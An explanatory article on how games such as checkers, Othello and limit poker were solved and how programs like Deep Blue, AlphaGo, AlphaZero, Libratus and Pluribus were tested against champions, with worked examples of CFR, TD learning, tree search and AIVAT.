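Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Storing the result of each would take around 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. Searching forward from the start of the game to the end would require examining about 10^21 positions, even on very optimistic assumptions. Schaeffer's group avoided both by working forward from the start and backward from the end until the two calculations met.

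The backward half starts with one-piece positions, which are wins for the piece's owner. The program then solves every two-piece position, since play from there leads either to a one-piece position, whose result it already has, or to a repetition, which is a draw. It continues with three pieces, then four, and so on. The finished databases, compressed into 237 gigabytes, give the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

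That is only about one position in 13 million. The databases are still useful because checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and a search from the opening soon reaches a position with a known result.

In the forward half, one program kept track of the unfinished proof and chose which positions to examine next. Other computers searched each position with Chinook, which usually took about 15 seconds. If that did not settle the position, they spent 100 seconds on a search method designed for proofs. To find the outline of the proof quickly, the managing program at first counted any position that Chinook scored as clearly winning as a proven win. It then raised the required score in steps until only proven results counted.

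The first moves show why the proof could ignore most of the game. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. To show that Black can avoid losing, the group needed only one good opening move, and chose square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies. One leads to a proven draw, and the other six give Black at least a draw. To show that none of Black's other six opening moves wins, the group needed only one good reply by White to each. In total, it had to solve 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

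The forward search examined around 10^14 positions. The project took 18 years, including a break from 1996 to 2001. The group stopped after finishing the eight-piece databases because the remaining work was still too hard. When it restarted, newer computers repeated seven years of work in one month. The group finished the ten-piece databases in 2005 and the proof in 2007. The proof showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades.

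A calculation this long could contain mistakes, and the group had found errors in some of its early databases after the 1992 match. For the proof, it checked all the results for consistency, and other researchers independently verified some components. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that one wrong result 40 moves from the start would almost certainly not change the answer, because it would have to affect every choice on the way back. This argument is convincing for an isolated error but less so for a bug that affects many positions similarly, so the independent checks matter more.

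### Connect Four and Othello

Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, has about 10^14 positions. Allis solved it in 1988 and showed that the first player can force a win on the standard board of seven columns and six rows.

Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that Othello would be the next popular game to be solved. Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* that it, like checkers, is a draw. Othello has about 10^28 positions, far more than checkers. Takizawa first estimated the value of almost three million positions that can arise after ten moves, then selected 2,587 whose estimated values, if correct, would together prove a draw. He confirmed all 2,587 estimates by solving about 1.5 billion positions from later in the game, with 36 squares still empty, and searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all.

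### How counterfactual regret minimisation works

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. It has about 3 × 10^17 possible states, fewer than checkers. But working backwards from the end doesn't solve it, because a position with hidden cards can't be valued in isolation. In the 1990s, two leading researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game.

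Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, announced a strategy, played by a program called Cepheus, that comes extremely close to a Nash equilibrium. They computed it with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, usually shortened to CFR. The basic procedure is:

1. At every decision point, start by choosing each action with equal probability.
2. Play the current strategy against itself, and calculate how much each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy.
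3. Subtract what the current strategy earns on average. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action. CFR multiplies it by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this decision, assuming that the player tries to reach it.
4. Add the result to a running total for each action.
5. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative, and repeat.

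Suppose a player faces a bet and can fold, call or raise. Folding always loses the three chips already in the pot, while the value of the other actions changes as the opponent's strategy changes. These are invented numbers for three rounds, leaving out the weighting in step 3. Each cell lists fold, call and raise in that order:

| Round | Probabilities | Chips earned | Strategy's average | Regrets | Running totals |
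|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −3, 1, 2 | 0 | −3, 1, 2 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | −3, 1, −2 | −1 | −2, 2, −1 | −5, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | −3, −7, −11 | −8 | 5, 1, −3 | 0, 4, −2 |

After the first round, calling and raising have positive totals of 1 and 2, so the player calls a third of the time and raises two thirds. The opponent then adjusts and raising becomes costly, so the player shifts towards calling. By the third round the opponent is betting only with very strong hands, and folding is easily the best choice. But the player's total for folding has only risen from −5 to 0, so in round four the player still calls every time.

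Oskari Tammelin removed this delay with CFR+, a version of the algorithm that resets every negative total to zero after each round. In the example, folding would then start round three with a total of 0 and end it with 5, compared with 4 for calling and 0 for raising. In the next round, the player would fold five-ninths of the time. In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), Tammelin reported that CFR+ was typically at least ten times as fast as earlier versions.

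As the rounds continue, each player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which means that no fixed alternative would have done noticeably better. When this holds for both players in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. According to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), the best proven limit on the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error could take four times as many rounds. In practice, CFR+ needed far fewer. For Cepheus, the latest strategy was less exploitable than the average one, so the team used the latest.

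An extended version of the paper (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that the game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after removing duplicates that differ only in ways such as swapped suits. The computation ran for 1,579 rounds on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores and took 68.5 days, equivalent to about 900 years on one core.

### Why a lifetime of poker could not expose Cepheus

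Bowling and colleagues calculated the best possible reply to Cepheus and found that it would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. They computed this figure, called exploitability, over the whole game tree, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone has found the winning reply.

Cepheus is therefore not quite perfect, and the team calls the game "essentially weakly solved". To justify the phrase, they imagined someone who plays the best possible reply without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 61,320,000 hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over *n* hands, the standard deviation of the average is 5/√*n*, and a conventional test at the 95% level requires an average at least 1.64 times that size:

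1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

The perfect opponent's expected advantage of 0.000986 is slightly below this threshold. After those 70 years, the opponent would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but luck could easily move the total by 40,000 in either direction, so Cepheus would have about a 6% chance of finishing ahead.

The threshold is a convention based on human endurance. A computer playing billions of hands could detect the difference, but the strategy is safe for any practical purpose. The solution also confirmed that the dealer has an advantage, worth between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand.

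### Which benchmark games remain unsolved

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* lists only two of the ten games in the Game Arena as fully solved, checkers and Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four). Researchers have solved Dots and Boxes on some small boards and Lines of Action on boards up to six by six. Chess is unsolved, although exact tables cover endgames with up to seven pieces.

The number of positions in chess is roughly the square of the number in checkers. Takizawa speculates that chess might be solved next, but thinks it might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. He also puts Go among the games in which programs are superhuman but not perfect. The solved version of backgammon has three pieces a side instead of fifteen.

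No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is also unsolved. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) reports that the game has more than 10^160 decision points.

In Hanabi, Diplomacy and other games that are not both two-player and zero-sum, even what an AI should aim for is unclear, because equilibrium play does not guarantee good results with unfamiliar players.

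### What a solution leaves out

As in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play gives up some winnings against weak opponents. Bowling and colleagues measured how much by playing Cepheus against older poker programs and comparing its winnings with those of the best possible reply to each one. The figures are thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Best reply wins | Cepheus wins |
|---|---|---|
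| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus won every match, but against most of these programs it won less than a tenth of the maximum possible. Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008 but lost less to Cepheus, so it would have looked like an improvement from match results alone.

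Cepheus wins comfortably against people who make many mistakes. Over 3.56 million hands against visitors to a public website, it won 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The team ranked regular visitors on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that luck in the ranking hands would not distort the results. Even the top fifth lost 87 thousandths per hand, more than the 50 that a professional commonly hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

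The same limitation appears in games with perfect information. When a position is a theoretical draw, a solution treats every move that keeps the draw as equally good, although some are much harder for a human opponent to answer. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) reports that a program relying only on a strong solution tends to end up in drawn positions where one small mistake would lose. Chinook's designers had dealt with this problem by making the program prefer draws that gave the opponent chances to go wrong. In a 1994 match against the champion Derek Oldbury, Chinook won three games, all of which it had already announced as drawn.

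A weak solution may not show how to exploit an opponent's mistake. The checkers proof only needs to establish a draw, so it doesn't have to show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake. Takizawa likewise doesn't guarantee that his Othello program takes advantage of one.

Solving a game also doesn't show that a program can learn a new one. Chinook's designers adjusted its scoring formula by hand because automatic methods gave worse results. Cepheus developed its strategy through self-play, but that strategy is a list of probabilities for one game, with no entry for a bet size that the limit rules forbid. The methods have been used much more widely than the strategies, and versions of CFR went into the programs that later beat professionals at no-limit hold'em.

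A solved game can still be a useful test for language models, because a model can't necessarily play the solution, and storing the whole checkers proof would take tens of terabytes. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, the checkers ratings of 39 models run from 0 for Grok 4.3 to 1,375 for Gemini 4 Carbon, a gap at which the stronger model should score more than 99.9%. Checkers would stop separating models only once they all played well enough to draw every game. In any position with ten pieces or fewer, organisers could also use the endgame databases to check exactly whether a model's move threw away a win or a draw, a check that is mostly unavailable in chess.

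## Matches against champions in backgammon, chess and Go

Nobody has solved chess, Go or full-size backgammon, so evidence of how well programs play them comes from results against other players. The most famous results are matches against champions. A champion is among the strongest opponents available and has reason to try hard, because a reputation and often prize money are at stake. The two sides agree on the rules and the clock in advance, and anyone can replay the games. However, people play slowly and get tired, so most of these matches have few games.

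A few games can give a misleading picture of a program's strength. In 1979, Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG beat the reigning world champion in a short match. Years later, Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that BKG would lose an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players. Tesauro reports both the win and the estimate in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

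### TD-Gammon's close results in backgammon

Deep search is impractical in backgammon. There are 21 possible rolls of the dice and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by several hundred. A program therefore has to be good at judging positions. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned to do this through self-play, using a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights:

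1. The network estimates how likely each side is to win from the current position, and how likely a win is to count double.
2. After each roll, the program scores every legal move and plays the best one. It does this for both sides.
3. It compares the new estimate with the previous one and adjusts the weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one.
4. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the new estimate.

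The adjustment to the weights *w* after turn *t* is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over turns k = 1 to t

Y is the estimate, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at turn *k*. The number λ determines how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If λ is 0.5 and the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the 0.6 estimate gets the full correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter.

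The weights were random at first, and early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that faced champions also received features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, so they did not rely on self-play alone.

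| Version | Opponents | Games | TD-Gammon's net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 | Several top players | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 |
| 3.1 | Davis | 100 | −8 |

The last result, from 1998, comes from *TD Gammon*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. All four samples are too small to show who was stronger. Even if every game were worth one point, luck would typically move the total by about 6 points over 40 games and 10 over 100. Doubled stakes make these swings larger.

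Backgammon players get around this problem with rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice. Rollouts of the 1998 match suggested that TD-Gammon lost 0.050 points per game through poor moves and Davis lost 0.183, although Davis won the match. A program that does rollouts can consistently misjudge certain positions, but Tesauro reports that experts almost always trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts. Some changed their play because of them. For the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, nearly all experts abandoned a bold move they had preferred for 30 years.

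Tesauro concluded that heavy computation during training could replace deep search during play. He was less sure that the method would work without dice, which had exposed the program to a wide range of positions. In a game like chess or Go, self-play might cover only a narrow set of positions unless the designers added randomness.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov's complaints

IBM's Deep Blue relied on searching during the game. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe how it chose a move:

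1. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to 29 others.
2. These searched a few moves further and passed their positions to 480 chips designed for chess.
3. The chips searched the last few moves and scored the final positions by adding up the values of about 8,000 possible features, from the location of a piece to the safety of a king.
4. The scores determined the best move by the minimax procedure, with shortcuts to skip lines that could not affect the choice.

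In the longer searches of the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions per second. In three minutes it could search about 12 turns ahead, six for each player, and it followed forcing sequences further. Grandmasters prepared its openings, and it drew on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The rematch in May 1997 also had six games, and each player had two hours for the first 40 moves. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5 and received the Fredkin prize for defeating a world champion in a regulation match. Kasparov's title was not at stake, and *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) calls the rematch an exhibition match.

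Kasparov lost the second game and suggested that a person had helped the machine. He asked for its logs and complained that IBM had not let him study the machine's recent games. IBM denied that anyone had intervened during play and said its staff had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed. It later published the logs but refused a rematch and retired the machine.

Campbell and colleagues give a technical explanation for the second game. Deep Blue's scoring formula gave a rook some credit for standing behind a pawn that might soon capture and open the line, and they say this feature was critically important. Their explanation doesn't require human help, but it would be hard to confirm by running the program again, because small timing differences between the processors could change its search.

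The complaint about preparation is more convincing. The full 1996 machine had played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov, and IBM's team redesigned the scoring formula partly in response to those games. Kasparov therefore had almost nothing to study about the new version, while the team could study his whole career. This advantage may have mattered less than it seems, since none of the openings prepared specifically for Kasparov came up.

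The score is weak evidence of superiority. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3.5 out of six. The match showed that a machine could beat the champion at a serious time control, but not that it would usually do so. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, thought that a faster chip might let a desktop or even a laptop beat the champion. Later results were clearer. In 2006, the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a standard desktop computer without any special chip.

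Deep Blue's win depended on its formula for scoring positions as well as its speed, which Schaeffer puts at 200 million positions per second, compared with two for a human. After the 1996 loss, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of its time on the formula. People had created and tuned most of the formula's features by hand, so the approach depended on experts being able to say what makes a chess position good.

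### AlphaGo's matches in Go

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for scoring Go positions. Stones don't have fixed values as chess pieces do, and a stone's value depends on stones far across the board.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used learned judgement instead. Their program AlphaGo, developed at Google's laboratory DeepMind, worked as follows:

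1. A policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, learned to predict the moves in games between human experts.
2. The policy network then improved through self-play.
3. A value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from any position.
4. During a match, the policy network directed the search towards promising moves, and the value network helped to score positions before the end of the game.

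Without search, the networks played about as well as the best earlier Go programs, which used search. This is better evidence of learned judgement than any match result, because a match tests the networks and the search together.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), neither side had a handicap, and the player who moved second received 7.5 points in compensation. Each side had two hours, followed by three 60-second countdown periods. The winner would receive $1 million, and the players would complete all five games whatever the score.

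AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. In the second game it played move 37, which Google estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which was just as unlikely, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake.

DeepMind had revealed AlphaGo only that January, so Lee had little time to study it. After the fourth game, one commentator thought Lee was reading the program better. Lee said after the match that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). His one win can't show whether he had found a lasting weakness. The 4–1 score doesn't rule out an even contest either, since a player with a 50% chance in each game would win at least four out of five about 19% of the time.

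AlphaGo's results in 2017 were much stronger evidence. By early January, an improved version had won 60 fast online games against professionals without a loss. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. Fast games favour machines, but in May AlphaGo also won all three games of a slower match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

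Google took the win over Lee as a good sign for applying the methods to other problems, because AlphaGo had found moves that people learn not to play. Google also acknowledged that AlphaGo was far from a machine that could learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. More specifically, AlphaGo showed, as Deep Blue had not, that a program could reach championship level in a game whose positions nobody knew how to score by hand.

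### How AlphaZero combines a network with tree search

AlphaGo began with human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely through self-play. In late 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They trained a separate copy of the new system, AlphaZero, for each game.

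AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs: a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. It uses them to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one path at a time. In training, it follows 800 paths before each move. At every branch, it balances moves that have done well so far against moves it has rarely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a rule of this kind. Without a term that is negligible for small searches, a move's priority is

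Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found after the move, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability that the network gave it. N is the number of times the search has chosen any move from this position, and *n* is the number of times it has chosen this one. These are invented numbers for two moves after 100 visits:

| Move | Q | P | n | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.63 |
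| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.68 |

Move A looks better so far, but the search tries B next because it has examined B much less. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the search adds the estimate to the average for each move that led there. If B keeps producing poor values, its priority falls and the search returns to A.

Self-play then improves the network:

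1. AlphaZero plays both sides, choosing moves more often the more the search visited them.
2. The finished game gives a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its estimate *v* is closer to *z* and its move probabilities *p* are closer to the shares of visits π.
4. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

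(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty for large weights

The shares of visits are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because they reflect what happened further down the tree. The network gradually learns to make choices in one step that previously required searching hundreds of paths, and the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, which helps with the lack of variety that had worried Tesauro.

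AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and a network whose structure matched the grid of the board, but no human games, opening book or formula for the value of a piece. Kasparov commented in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that people had always assumed chess required too much empirical knowledge for a machine to learn it so well from scratch.

### AlphaZero's two matches with Stockfish

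By 2017, a match with a human champion would have told researchers little about a new chess program, so DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a leading engine. AlphaZero won the first match without losing a game. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published objections from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors:

- A fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from spending extra time on critical positions, an ability its developers had worked hard on.
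- The version was a year old.
- It ran on more parallel threads than anyone had tested properly, with too little memory for storing positions it had already examined.

Romstad expected more draws under normal conditions. He also called the headline claim that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of learning "highly misleading" because of the hardware used. DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 specialised processors, and the full nine hours of chess training would have taken one of them about five years.

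*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the rematch, which dealt with most of the complaints. ChessBase's *Strategy University Vol. 4* gives the new memory setting.

| | First match | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
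| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's lead implied by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's implied lead fell by about half. The lead was still far too large to be luck, because with 1,000 games the margin of error on AlphaZero's score of 57% is about one percentage point, compared with almost 30 for a six-game match like Kasparov's.

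DeepMind also played AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black, but not enough to win the match. AlphaZero also lost some games because it randomised its openings slightly to avoid repeating games.

The hardware remained hard to compare because each program ran on a different type of processor. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero got much more out of each position, but it also did much more computation on each one. DeepMind had organised both matches and published only 210 games from the rematch. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero's method, provided independent evidence in 2019 when it beat Stockfish in the final of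 a major engine championship.

### What MuZero removed

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game had ended. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaced all three uses with a learned model. One part of its network converts the current board into a list of numbers. A second part predicts how those numbers change after a move, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the final result. Training rewards only accurate predictions of good moves and results, so the numbers don't have to describe a recognisable board.

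MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, its learned model remained reliable in searches about 100 times longer than those used in training, even though errors in such a model could easily build up over a long search.

The paper describes MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, which is true only inside the search. The program still received a list of legal moves for the actual position on the board, and the real game told it who had won. By this stage, the designers had removed most of the human chess and Go knowledge that earlier programs contained:

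| Program | How it judges positions | Human games | Rules inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Mostly hand-tuned formula | Used for openings | Supplied |
| AlphaGo | Learned | Used in training | Supplied |
| AlphaZero | Learned | None | Supplied |
| MuZero | Learned | None | Learned |

### Specialised engines and human players today

Specialised engines are now far stronger than the best human players at chess and Go. Robbins lists both among the games that AI programs have conquered. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the world's best chess players, said in 2017 that he "wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish". Engines have improved since, and Stockfish now uses a neural network to score positions.

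Matches against champions are therefore no longer a useful way to measure progress between engines, since a program that wins every game against people could be slightly or vastly stronger than they are. Developers instead play engines against one another in thousands of games. These games mostly test ordinary play, and researchers have found unusual strategies that beat Go programs far stronger than any human.

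## Matches with hidden information: poker, Stratego, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Strong poker and Stratego players vary their choices at random, because predictable play would give away what they hold. This makes match results harder to interpret, because the random choices add luck to the outcome, on top of the luck of the cards in poker.

### Why a bluff depends on the hands a player doesn't hold

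Suppose two poker players reach the last round of betting with 100 chips in the pot. The first player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and can bet 100 chips or not bet. The second player's hand beats only the worthless one.

A bluff wins the 100 chips in the pot if the second player folds, and loses 100 if they call. For the second player, calling a bluff wins 200 chips (the pot plus the bet), while calling the unbeatable hand loses 100. If *b* is the share of bets that are bluffs, a call earns an average of

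200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

This is zero when *b* is one third. If the first player bluffs less often than that, the second should always fold, and every bluff wins 100 chips. If the first player bluffs more often, the second should always call, and every bluff loses 100. The same bet with the same cards can therefore win or lose 100 chips, depending on how often the player makes it.

A player who always bets the unbeatable hand should bluff with half of the worthless ones, which makes *b* exactly one third. The player has to choose that half at random so that the opponent can't predict it. A player who bets the strong hand only half the time should also bluff half as often. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus, give this dependence as a reason why a program has to consider its strategy for the whole game, including situations that have not occurred.

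Bluffing works similarly in Stratego. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) describes a game in which DeepMind's program DeepNash chased an opponent's Colonel with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent concluded that the Scout was probably the Marshal, the strongest piece, and tried to ambush it with the Spy, which can capture a Marshal. DeepNash won the Spy while risking only a Scout. Opponents would have no reason to believe this bluff if DeepNash never chased pieces with its Marshal.

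### How AIVAT reduces the effect of luck

In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals. It lost by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit for all poker win rates below. Professionals consider that a huge margin. But *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance, even though each professional played for dozens of hours.

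Their method, AIVAT, estimates how much of a result came from luck and removes it. It needs a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth, and it needs to know the exact probabilities with which the program chooses its actions. It then makes three kinds of correction:

1. After each random card, it subtracts the estimated value of the situation that arose and adds the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come.
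2. It does the same for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff.
3. It averages over the other hands that the program could have held. The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

Here is the first correction with invented numbers. One card in four helps the program, and the estimated values are 10 chips if it comes and −2 if it doesn't. The average estimate is 1 chip. Suppose that the program actually wins 12 chips with the good card and loses 2 without it:

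| Card | Probability | Actual result | Correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 12 | 1 − 10 = −9 | 3 |
| Bad | 3/4 | −2 | 1 − (−2) = 3 | 1 |

The actual and corrected results both average 1.5 chips, but the correction shrinks the gap between the two cases from 14 chips to 2. The average is right even though the estimate for the good card was wrong, because the corrections always average zero, as Burch and colleagues prove in general. A bad estimate makes AIVAT less useful but doesn't favour either side, and players can't improve their measured results by playing to suit the method.

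AIVAT can't remove the luck in the human's random choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. In the match described next, it still reduced the standard deviation of the results by 85%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so 3,000 hands with AIVAT were about as informative as 130,000 without it.

### DeepStack and Libratus in two-player no-limit poker

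Earlier poker programs solved a simplified version of the game in advance, treating similar hands and bet sizes as identical. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, instead introduced a program that works out a new strategy every time it has to act:

1. DeepStack keeps two lists. One gives the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible hand. The other gives a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each of theirs.
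2. It uses counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the solution of limit poker, to plan the next few actions for every hand that it could hold. The plan has to keep the opponent within the limits on the second list.
3. Where the plan stops, a neural network estimates what each hand is worth to each player. The estimate depends on how likely both players are to hold each hand.
4. DeepStack picks an action at random using the planned probabilities, updates its lists and throws the plan away.

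It could do this in under five seconds on one graphics card by considering only a few bet sizes for each player. The networks learned from 11 million randomly generated poker situations and used no human games.

Late in 2016, 33 professional poker players from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack over the internet. DeepStack won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after AIVAT's correction for luck, which is more than 20 standard errors above zero. Eleven players completed the 3,000 hands requested of them. DeepStack beat this group by an average of 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of the eleven.

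The result clearly shows that DeepStack was better than this group, but it is less clear how strong the group was. The published figures imply that the 22 players who stopped early lost about 740, close to the 750 a player loses by folding every hand, so they either played this form of poker badly or had stopped trying. The players had declared themselves professionals when they registered, and only the top three received prize money.

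Libratus faced stronger opposition in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm, then at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em for a 120,000-hand match with a $200,000 prize pool. They played from morning to evening for 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Libratus beat all four players, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand overall.

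Libratus combined three methods. Before the match, it computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game through self-play. From the third betting round onwards, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand and checked it against the blueprint, so that the opponent could gain little or nothing by changing how they played. In the background during the match, it also added strategies for important bets that the professionals had made but the blueprint had left out.

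Communications of the ACM reports that the professionals planned mainly to find weaknesses in Libratus, and that these repairs frustrated that plan. The match therefore tested a system that could change along with its opponents. Without the repairs, Libratus might have won by less, or the professionals might eventually have found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. The result is still better evidence of superhuman play than DeepStack's larger margin, because Libratus's opponents were specialists who had money at stake and nearly three weeks to adapt.

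### Pluribus and the missing guarantee in six-player poker

One reason Brown and Sandholm gave for testing Libratus with two players was that players at a larger table can collude, and a weak player can make a mediocre one look good by losing chips to that player. They took on these problems with their next program, Pluribus. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes it as stronger than top professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

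Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus beat professional poker players in two experiments. In one, it played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker, facing five at a time. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

After AIVAT's corrections, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the five professionals, with a standard error of 25. If it had been only as good as the other players, it would have had about a 3% chance of doing this well. This is statistically significant, but much less decisive than the two-player results. The win rates aren't directly comparable, since the other five players were also winning chips from one another.

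In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee doesn't extend to six players, because one opponent's mistake can make Pluribus lose chips and benefit another player. The evidence for Pluribus's strength is therefore its results against these professionals, under rules that prohibit collusion.

In the experiment with five copies of Pluribus, the human faces five opponents with the same fixed strategy and has nobody to cooperate with, even by accident. A win for Pluribus there shows that one person could not beat a table of its copies. The experiment with five humans is better evidence of how Pluribus does at an ordinary table.

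### DeepNash's place on the Stratego ladder

Stratego has far too many hidden arrangements for lists like DeepStack's, so DeepNash did without search and chose its moves directly from a neural network. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with a procedure designed to stop self-play from going in circles:

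1. Change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty for departing from a fixed reference strategy.
2. Let the program learn through self-play until its strategy settles. In small games, the penalty guarantees that it will.
3. Make the new strategy the reference and start again.

In small games, repeating these steps provably leads to an equilibrium of the original game. In Stratego, a neural network only approximates the procedure.

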